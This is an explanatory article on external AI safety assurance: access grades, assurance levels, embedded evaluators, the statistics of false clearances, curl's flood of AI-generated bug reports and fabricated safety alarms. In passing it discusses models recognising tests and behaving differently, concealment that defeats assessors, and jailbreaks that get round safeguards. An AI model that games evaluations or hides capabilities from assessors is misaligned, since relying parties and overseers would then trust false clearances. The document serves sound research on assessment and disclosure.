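# How external AI assurance can be abused or can mislead: spam, fabricated alarms, extraction of others' work and false clearance

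## What external AI assurance is and how a verdict can be wrong

External AI assurance is the assessment of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by a body independent of the developer, so that others can rely on the result. Financial auditing, aircraft certification and the laboratory testing of household appliances are much older applications of the same principle. AI assurance has developed mainly around "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because a few companies build them and keep most of the details private. Outsiders cannot easily check for themselves whether such a model would help someone culture a pathogen or whether it lies to its users, and they have some reason not to rely on the claims of the company selling it.

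The terms in this field do not yet have settled meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by nearly fifty people from assessment bodies, universities and think tanks, uses "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or an organisation, and "assessment" for both. It defines an audit as a systematic assessment which gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that a company meets a standard. A frontier AI audit also needs deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of its lowest level.

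### From submission to published verdict

An assessment involves four parties. The developer builds the system. The submitter sends a system, a claim or a report of danger to the assessor, who examines it and reaches a verdict. The relying party is the customer, regulator, insurer or member of the public who acts on that verdict. The developer and submitter are usually the same company, but an outside researcher who reports a dangerous flaw in someone else's model is also a submitter. The relying party is in the weakest position because it normally sees a summary of the conclusions and little of the evidence.

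Suppose a developer is about to release a model and claims that it would give no real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. At intake, the developer submits this claim to an assessor, and they agree on what the assessor will examine. Some assessors may also accept claims and reports from strangers, which exposes them to two problems. A **spam submission** is sent with little or no care for whether it is true or useful, and takes more work to check than to send. A **fabricated alarm** is a report of danger that its author knows to be false or has staged. Most assessments of unreleased frontier models begin with a private contract between a developer and an assessor it already knows, so both problems mainly affect services that accept reports from anyone.

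Next the developer gives the assessor access. **Extraction** means using the assessment process to obtain someone else's confidential work. It becomes possible at this stage because the assessor's staff may see unreleased models, source code or training methods that a rival would pay for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think leaks of proprietary information are unlikely, but add that an assessor who reviews several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. An accidental leak would not be extraction, though it might harm the developer just as much.

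The assessor then tests the system, typically by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, an assessor may instead re-run the developer's own tests, review whether those tests measure the right thing, or examine the whole argument that leads from the evidence to a claim of safety. Each method can miss different problems. In the weapons example, correctly re-running a quiz on pathogens would confirm the score but would not show whether the quiz measures anything beyond general microbiology. A review of the method would catch that, but would miss a mistake that appears only when somebody runs the test. A review of the argument relies on documents that describe how the safeguards were meant to work, which may differ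 from how they work in practice.

A verdict can also be wrong if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe that nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

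An assessor usually reports that it found no evidence of a particular capability in a given number of weeks with a certain kind of access, and seldom just calls the system "safe". Such a report becomes a clearance if the assessor concludes that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, or if readers take the report to mean that. A **false clearance** covers a use in which the system is in fact dangerous. An overread clearance is an accurate but narrow verdict that readers apply to things nobody tested, for instance by treating a good result on pathogens as a sign that the model is no use to hackers.

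Before publication, the developer may ask for redaction (the removal of confidential material from the report) and for time to fix the problems found. OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time for fixes before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Both requests can be reasonable, but they can also lead to an **ownership dispute**, a disagreement over who owns the findings or who may publish them. Such a dispute can delay or suppress a warning that relying parties needed.

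### How much the assessor can see

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three grades. With black-box access, the assessor can only send the model queries and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. White-box access is full access, which lets the assessor read the model's activations (the signals that pass through the network as it works) and fine-tune the model (train it further).

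For example, when a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, an ordinary user cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and refuses. An assessor with black-box access can partly distinguish the two if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and switches off the classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs. Rare behaviour is still hard to find this way. If a model would give a dangerous answer once in fifty thousand attempts, a thousand attempts will very probably miss it, but log-probabilities can help the assessor estimate how likely that answer is. Fine-tuning can reveal still more, because a little extra training may bring out an ability that no prompt did.

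The assessor's knowledge of the model and the time allowed also matter. Knowing about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own results helps the assessor decide where to probe. With enough time, it can design tests for that model and rerun any that broke. In practice, assessors often get too little time. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days for OpenAI's Astra model and cut the scope of its work to fit. It then got only four days, according to its own disclosure, which NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

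Giving assessors more access also creates risks for the developer. Log-probabilities alone can let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and an assessor who has tested the safety classifiers knows how to get past them. So access that makes a false clearance less likely also makes extraction easier. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, non-disclosure agreements and separation of duties can probably contain the danger, as they do in other industries. They concede that some more ambitious technical tools, such as secure enclaves that let two parties compute on secrets without revealing them, are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

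### The four AI Assurance Levels

Access determines what an assessor could have looked at, but it doesn't by itself settle how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express that confidence. They intend the scale for audits of whole companies, though an audit at the lowest level covers little more than one system.

| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
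|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, safety documents, interviews across several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
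| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new techniques of evasion |

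The important difference on the scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, the auditor can find honest mistakes and carelessness but assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. From AAL-3 up, the auditor also tries to catch deception. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, so every clearance a relying party is likely to see in 2026 depends to some extent on the developer's honesty. Price also favors the lower levels. The paper gives estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

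A 2025 review by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, shows how external assurance can rely on the developer. METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count the result among the first AAL-1 audits. Near the start, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time. It did receive material that outsiders never saw, including an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR later reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drawing on answers to more than two dozen questions and on five passages missing from the public version. It tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had shaped its conclusions, so readers can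 see roughly where the review depends on trusting Anthropic, but they cannot check whether the company's answers were true.

### Who does this work in late 2026

Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom estimated to NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Governments run some of them, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test models before release but need the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). FedScoop reported in *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* that the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, authorised Scale AI in early 2025 to assess models on its behalf, to widen its reach. Scale AI is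 a commercial firm that mainly sells training data. Developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute.

Independent research organisations, many of them non-profits, do much of the technical work. They include METR, SecureBio, Transluce (which builds tools for studying the behaviour of AI agents) and Apollo Research (which looks for signs that a model is covertly working against its developer). Commercial firms such as the consultancy Accenture have recently joined them. Funding sources vary, and some assessors take no money from developers.

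Since September 2026 developers have also promised embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge on 12 September, and six days later the company named Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. Six METR employees followed in October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, except to a few categories such as customer data and exchanges with lawyers. The models' architecture is also normally off limits, because the evaluators may work for other developers and Anthropic fears leaks.

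On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their tasks differ. METR will examine alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire is therefore at least partly a contractor. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. However good the access, that is shorter than the months AAL-2 requires.

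Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in September of "employee-like access", and several researchers object that the programme falls well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and the investigations but judged that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems about right, because even the narrower terms give assessors more access than most of them had a year earlier, when ordinary public access was the norm.

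### False alarms, false clearances and the value of a pass

An honest and competent assessor will still make mistakes. A false alarm is a warning about a system that is in fact safe; unlike a fabricated alarm, it involves no deceit. A false clearance is a verdict that a system is safe when it is not. For capabilities, Charnock and colleagues call it a false positive when evaluators overestimate a model's dangerous capabilities, and a false negative when such capabilities exist but go undetected. A missed capability can lead to a false clearance, but does not always do so, since other safeguards may keep the system harmless in the use being assessed.

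Suppose an assessor scores each system on a set of dangerous tasks and flags every system above a cut-off. Dangerous systems score higher on average, but the two groups overlap because some safe systems do well on the tasks and some dangerous ones do badly. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous systems but also flags more safe ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the assessor needs evidence that separates the groups better. This is Charnock and colleagues' main argument for deeper access and longer assessments.

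A relying party wants to know something slightly different from the test's error rates, namely how likely a system is to be dangerous given that the assessor has cleared it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Let *p* be the share of submitted systems that are dangerous, *d* the chance that the test flags a dangerous system, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a safe one. Then

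P(dangerous, given cleared) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ ( *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) )

The top line is the share of all systems that are dangerous and pass, and the bottom line is the share of all systems that pass.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not estimates for real AI systems. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The first two rows assume that the test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

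| Test | Dangerous systems cleared | Safe systems cleared | False alarms | Share of cleared systems that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of dangerous systems | 30 | 855 | 45 | 3.4% |
| Concealment cuts detection to 20% | 80 | 855 | 45 | 8.6% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 20% | 10 | 720 | 180 | 1.4% |

Before any test, a relying party should put the chance of danger at 10%. A clearance from the test in the top row lowers that to 3.4%, a useful reduction. If developers or models learn to hide the danger, so that the test catches only one dangerous system in five, a clearance lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.6%, so it provides almost no information. The stricter threshold gives relying parties the most reliable clearances, but it flags 180 safe systems along with 90 dangerous ones, so two in three warnings are false. Developers would complain, and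 people might eventually stop heeding the warnings.

The drop in detection rate from the first row to the second is hard to notice from outside. The number of false alarms stays the same, and the assessor clears 935 systems instead of 885, which could easily look like an improvement in the industry. A relying party that still believes the detection rate is 70% will estimate the danger at well under half its true level. Nearly all the value of a clearance comes from the detection rate, *d*. Even if the concealed test never flagged a safe system, 8.2% of the cleared systems would still be dangerous.

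The problem is even harder to see when dangerous systems are rare. If 1% of systems were dangerous and the test caught a fifth of the dangerous ones, an assessor could truthfully announce that more than 99% of the systems it cleared were safe, but that would be barely above the 99% that were safe before testing.

A second assessor helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent tests were each as good as the one in the top row, about 1.1% of the systems that passed both would be dangerous. If both tests miss the same systems, for example because the model can detect that it is being tested, the second pass adds almost no evidence of safety, even though two certificates look more reassuring than one.

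This reasoning assumes that danger is a yes-or-no property and that somebody knows the rates. Real verdicts concern degrees of risk in particular uses, and an assessor of frontier models has no long record of comparable systems from which to estimate *p* or *d*. Mallen told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure" results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. An assessor can count the dangerous systems it has caught, but it can't tell which of the systems it cleared are also dangerous.

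## Floods of worthless submissions

Any service that accepts reports from strangers has to spend time on each one to find out whether it is worth reading. That was tolerable when a convincing report took hours to write, but a language model can now produce one in minutes. Most of the evidence about the effects comes from software security, and the fullest record comes from curl, a free program and library for moving data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has about thirty billion installations. No comparable flood at an AI assessor seems to be on public record, so for AI assurance this failure is still only feared.

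### What counts as spam

Spam requires both a careless sender and a report that takes more work to check than to send. This imbalance makes a flood possible, since one careless person can create work for a whole team. But the imbalance alone isn't a sign of abuse. An expert may need ten minutes to describe a subtle flaw that takes two days to confirm, and the assessor should welcome that report.

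A true report written by a chatbot isn't spam if somebody checked it before sending it. In November 2026, an automated scanner run by Anthropic sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities at the maintainers' request. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, found no bug behind three and judged one completely wrong. The reports were too long and exaggerated the danger, yet 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing. If someone pastes in unread chatbot output that happens to be true, it is still spam under the definition, but the assessor has to act on it. The label is therefore more useful for deciding how to treat a submitter than for deciding whether to read a report.

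Whether a duplicate report is spam depends on what the sender could have known. Two researchers who find the same flaw independently have both done honest work, and on a private channel neither can see the other's report. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained in 2026 that duplicate AI-generated reports had made its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to a Tom's Hardware article cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). Linux was switching to a public system, where people can check existing reports before sending their own, so anyone who reports a known flaw there without checking is spamming.

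A flood of valid reports isn't spam, though it can exhaust the same people. When someone sends a flood of reports to bury a true one, every report in the flood is spam, because the sender doesn't care whether any of them is right. Any that the sender knows are false are also fabricated alarms. Making junk unprofitable won't help much against this sender, who wants delay, not a reward. The threat is hypothetical as far as the public record shows.

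### How a queue fails

Suppose an assessor can complete 20 checks a week, reports arrive at random, and the length of a check also varies at random. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to completion, in weeks, is

1 ÷ (checks per week − arrivals per week)

When 10 reports arrive a week, each takes half a working day on average. At 19 a week, each takes a full week. At 21, there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by about one report a week and the wait grows with it.

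Delays grow faster as arrivals approach the assessor's capacity. Going from 10 arrivals to 15 adds another half-day to the wait, while going from 15 to 19 adds four days, so an assessor may notice little wrong until shortly before the service breaks down. Genuine reports wait as long as worthless ones. The formula doesn't depend on whether reports are genuine, so a flood of valid reports can do as much harm to the service as spam. Someone who wanted to delay a warning could send 200 junk reports just ahead of it. If the assessor worked through them in order, the warning would wait ten weeks.

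Assessors can pick out the submissions that look urgent, but submitters exaggerate severity where rewards rise with it. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg complained that submitters claimed every report curl received was critical.

### The curl bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find security flaws. curl opened its own in April 2019 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By the time the programme closed, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments, and he was proud of the result.

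Some submitters had always searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported any they found, in the hope of a few dollars. The maintainers could dismiss most of these reports at a glance, but language models made worthless reports harder to dismiss. On 28 December 2023 a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was in proper English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the flaw, asked where it was, and closed the report that afternoon after several rounds of invented answers. Another report, in May 2025, included output from a faked debugging session, and the function at issue did not exist in curl.

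The share of reports maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered. The April 2026 figure comes from *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Stenberg. The first two rows overlap.

| Period or batch | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) |
| Start of the bounty to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
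| 2025 | — | below 5% |
| By April 2026 | — | about 16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

These percentages also depend on the maintainers' standards, which were tightened in autumn 2026, so the last row isn't strictly comparable. The percentages also exclude ordinary bugs. Up to the end of 2023, about a third of reports identified either a vulnerability or a lesser bug. In 2026, lesser bugs alone made up about 43% of reports, and adding vulnerabilities brings the total to more than half.

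Stenberg tried milder measures before he stopped paying. He asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. When he banned users, they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. He thought human reports had got worse too, and many reporters argued hard for the severity of their finding but rarely helped to fix anything. On 31 January 2026 curl ended the rewards and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub.

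curl stopped paying for reports and moved to GitHub at the same time, so the effect of either change is hard to judge. Only eight reports came in during the month on GitHub, one of them real, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 27 February 2026. GitHub's tools did not suit the team, and new reports arrived as soon as curl went back to HackerOne. Some of the lull was probably due to submitters not knowing where to send reports. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 13 March 2026 that no reporter had questioned the end of payments.

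The reports became much better around that time, but by May curl was receiving more than one a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg, who normally works more than fifty hours a week, was working longer than ever, and his wife voiced concern about it for the first time. In the autumn he wrote that worthless AI reports had practically vanished since the spring and that a high volume of good ones was a much harder problem.

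curl has since tried to limit the load. As Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*, the project refused all vulnerability reports in July. One person wrote to him privately anyway and he ignored the message, he admits in *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), which calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up. But on 15 September an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. If the same report had come at the start of July, it would have waited a month. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report everything below high severity in public, so that others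 can share the work.

Ending the payments probably did not cause the improvement in reports. Models got better over the same months, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, saw a similar change, as Liu and colleagues note. Genuine reports also kept coming without the payments. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in almost seven years of bounties. Many came from companies with their own reasons to look for them. Staff at Aisle, which sells AI-powered security tools, have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over the last year or so.

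### Whether other projects had the same trouble

Bounties may well attract junk reports, but evidently they are neither enough to cause a flood nor necessary for one. Stenberg suspects that money explains much of the flood of 2025, but the comparisons he gives don't fully support this. In HackerOne's data, other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had flat or slightly falling volumes over the same four quarters. At his talk in February 2026, an audience member said that reports to a project with no bounty had risen by 600%.

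Liu and colleagues collected the broadest data, 120,918 bug reports from 101 popular open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They used language models to classify each report and the maintainers' response, with human review of disagreements. The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while total volume stayed fairly stable. Among reports that had received a verdict, those involving AI were about as likely to be valid as others from the same project and quarter. The reports were mostly about ordinary bugs in public trackers, and reports from people who hid their use of AI would have been counted in the comparison group. Even so, curl's experience in 2025 looks more like a problem of prominent security channels than of bug reporting in general.

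In the same data, though, 62% of the reports in which AI itself had found the bug still had no clear verdict. Maintainers had not rejected these reports at a significantly higher rate, and the missing verdicts are what one would expect if they lacked time to check. Participants at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns public identifiers to known vulnerabilities, also described rising workloads at every stage, from sorting reports to fixing the flaws.

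### Flaws that appear only in some runs

A maintainer who doubts a report about curl can read the code and reject the report if the function it describes doesn't exist. But a language model may give a harmful answer to a prompt once and harmless answers the next hundred times. One failed attempt to reproduce a reported flaw is therefore weak evidence that the report is false.

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one out of 200 runs of a prompt, and that runs are independent. An assessor who tries the prompt 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may dismiss an honest report as junk. To have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw, the assessor needs about 600 runs. If a chemist has to read each answer, checking the report takes far more work than writing it. Careless submitters benefit from the same difficulty, because it is hard to show that the answer they allege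 never appeared.

The assessor can reduce the problem by asking submitters how often the flaw appears. If a prompt really works in 30% of runs, as a submitter claims, the chance of 20 failures in a row is less than one in a thousand, so 20 straight failures are enough to refute the claim. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that reports about a model's outputs include statistics of this kind. The assessor also needs to test the same system as the submitter. The developer may have changed the model or its filters since the report, and the same model can behave differently through a website and through a third-party product.

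So curl's experience partly applies to AI. The gap between the effort of sending a report and the effort of checking it is at least as wide for AI flaws, and the queue works the same way. But there is no direct evidence yet of how many people would send junk to an AI assessor. At present, reporting channels are more often closed than flooded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers offering a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

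### What the defences cost honest outsiders

The obvious defence is a filter that rejects poor reports before an expert sees them. Suppose it passes 90% of genuine reports and 10% of worthless ones. Both cases below assume 150 genuine reports. These make up 15% of all reports in the first case, close to curl's share before 2025, and 5% in the second, close to its share during 2025.

| Intake | Genuine reports passed | Worthless reports passed | Genuine share after the filter |
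|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reports, 15% genuine | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 3,000 reports, 5% genuine | 135 | 285 | 32% |
| As above, but half the junk gets through | 135 | 1,425 | 9% |

The filter saves a lot of work, but when the junk triples, the expert's load nearly doubles for the same 135 discoveries. The last row shows what happens if junk reports become more convincing. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that good writing used to go along with careful analysis, and that it is now hard to tell whether a well-structured report describes a real vulnerability. Liu and colleagues found no significant link between using AI to write a report and its validity.

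In every row the filter also rejects 15 genuine reports. Some will come from people who used AI to write in a language they don't speak well, which Stenberg considers perfectly fine. A filter that looked for machine-like prose would be most likely to reject these reports. HackerOne told Help Net Security that it helps programmes filter noise early (*AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). A better filter would test the claim itself. curl does this with proposed code changes, which have to pass about 200 automated checks before anyone spends time on them. An AI assessor could similarly run a submitted prompt a few hundred times on the named version and have its experts review only the outputs that look dangerous.

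Requiring submitters to reproduce the problem they report shifts more of that work to them. In Liu and colleagues' data, reports whose submitters had used AI to reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, after adjustment for other differences. But maintainers still rejected 24% of the AI-generated reproductions they evaluated, against 5% of others. For AI flaws, the requirement would also exclude ordinary users who saw one alarming answer and can't make 600 more attempts. Some people could not comply safely without a safe harbour, because repeated probing may break the developer's terms of use. A reasonable compromise is to require a stated success rate for claims about jailbreaks, and to accept one-off sightings in a separate queue where the assessor looks for patterns.

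Deposits can make junk reports unprofitable. Suppose a junk report costs $0.50 to produce and has a 1% chance of winning $500. The sender gains $4.50 on average ($5 in expected reward minus the $0.50 cost), so a spammer would send thousands. A $5 deposit, forfeited if the assessor rejects the report, costs the sender $4.95 on average and turns the gain into a loss of $0.45. But if better models raise the chance of success to 2%, the same deposit leaves a profit of $4.60. Someone trying to bury a warning under 200 junk reports would lose about $1,000 in deposits, which is cheap if a product launch depends on delaying the warning.

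An honest researcher with a 50% chance of winning $500 would hardly notice the deposit. The deposit matters more to someone who expects no reward and only wants to warn others, or who has no easy way to pay from abroad. Stenberg rejected an entry fee partly for that reason and partly because refunds and disputed payments would create work, but he said curl might have to reconsider.

Reputation scores avoid payments but depend on a submitter's history. HackerOne's scores did not protect curl, and the person who reported the invented buffer overflow had a decent score. Scores also disadvantage newcomers, who may be most of the submitters. The 3,000 AI-involved reports in Liu and colleagues' sample came from 2,316 accounts, or about 1.3 reports each. I would use a low score only to move a report down the queue.

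Ending rewards is the simplest measure. Curl seems to have lost little by doing so, but an AI assessor might lose more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Curl had offered cash and let anyone submit, a combination AI developers have so far mostly avoided. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but only from researchers it has accepted and bound to secrecy. Its newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is open to anyone but pays nothing.

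### Standard flaw reports and a jailbreak clearinghouse

Several researchers want to make it easier to report AI flaws, which could help spammers as well as honest outsiders. Longpre and Appel proposed a standard AI Flaw Report, with fields for the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

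*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of the form, built after surveying 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Submitters wanted short forms, while the people who sort the reports wanted detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows up to 30 in all, depending on the answers to early questions. It also asks whether a flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it on purpose, which should help recipients decide what to read first. The paper leaves the effect on sorting times to future research.

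FLARE-AI can send one report to many recipients. This saves a researcher who has found a genuine flaw from filling in ten forms, but a single junk report could waste 20 hours if ten recipients each spend two hours on it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the routing if it lacks proper access controls. The risk is small for now because, at launch in July 2026, the system delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). One route leads to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its experts review each report before they contact the affected companies, according to CMU, the university that hosts it. If they review reports well, junk sent by this route takes up only their team's time.

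Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to build a permanent clearinghouse for jailbreaks along the same lines. It would take reports all year round from accredited submitters, grade them on a severity scale agreed with the developers, and tell all affected companies and relevant governments at once, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help submitters publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how quickly each company fixed its flaws.

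One of curl's main problems was that banned spammers returned under new names. Accreditation would make this much harder, but submitters would lose their anonymity. Only 3 of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey offered anonymity, but it matters to insiders and to anyone who fears a lawsuit. A tiered system might work better, in which anyone could submit but only accredited submitters could earn rewards.

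A shared service would also handle ordinary fluctuations better. Five separate assessors, each able to check 20 reports a week and receiving 19, take a week on average to finish a report. If they pooled their staff and shared the work freely, they could check 100 reports a week and would receive 95, and the average would fall to a fifth of a week, even before they merged duplicates. But six extra reports a week would then overload the service and delay warnings about every developer's models at once.

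## Fabricated and inflated safety alarms

Most people who sent junk reports to curl did not care whether the reports were true. Someone who fabricates an alarm tries to make it convincing, so a filter that catches careless reports may well miss it. The public record for 2025 and 2026 seems to contain no proven fabrication of a safety alarm about an AI system, but it does contain forgeries about other subjects, disputed claims about AI products and a good deal of sincere exaggeration.

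### Five kinds of alarm

A disputed safety alarm can be one of five kinds. The first is an invented danger. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a case from January 2026, in which a Reddit user posing as a software engineer used AI-generated evidence to accuse an unnamed food-delivery app of rigging its platform against customers and drivers. The second is a staged demonstration, in which the author secretly arranges the alarming result, for instance by instructing a model to threaten its user and then cropping the instruction out of the screenshot. The third is a real flaw that the author exaggerates. The fourth is an honest mistake, and the fifth is a true alarm that the accused calls false.

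| Alarm | What a check can show | What depends on someone's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Invented danger | The flaw does not exist, or a document is forged | Whether the person reporting it forged the evidence or believed it |
| Staged demonstration | The result disappears without hidden help | Whether the author meant to hide the help |
| Exaggerated flaw | The flaw is real, but the claimed harm does not follow | Whether the author believed the larger claim |
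| Honest mistake | The same as any of the above | The author believed the report |
| True alarm, denied | The flaw is real and as serious as claimed | Whether the accused knew this when denying it |

An honest mistake can look the same from outside as a fabricated or exaggerated alarm. A technical check can establish whether the danger is real, but only drafts, messages, trading records or a confession are likely to show what the author knew. Forged evidence comes closest to proving intent. *Viral Reddit whistleblower exposed as AI hoax* (Gülen, 2026) reports that the Reddit hoaxer had produced a fake 18-page technical document. But people who pass on a forgery may be sincere. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that some news outlets treated the allegations as credible before journalists exposed them.

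A company's denial is weak evidence of whether an alarm is true. *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the chief executive said he would fire anyone who tolerated the practices described in the Reddit post, and the accusation was later found to be based on forgeries. St. Jude Medical, a maker of heart devices, denied an alarm just as firmly in 2016, but regulators later confirmed the flaws.

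### Who stands to gain

A false alarm can delay a rival's launch, win a bounty or serve a political campaign. It can also make money for short sellers, who borrow a company's shares, sell them and profit if the price falls before they buy them back. An extortionist might threaten to publish an alarm unless the developer pays. The threat could work even if the developer knows the alarm is false, if refuting it publicly would delay the launch for longer than the developer can accept. There are no documented examples of either the stock-market fraud or the extortion in AI assurance so far.

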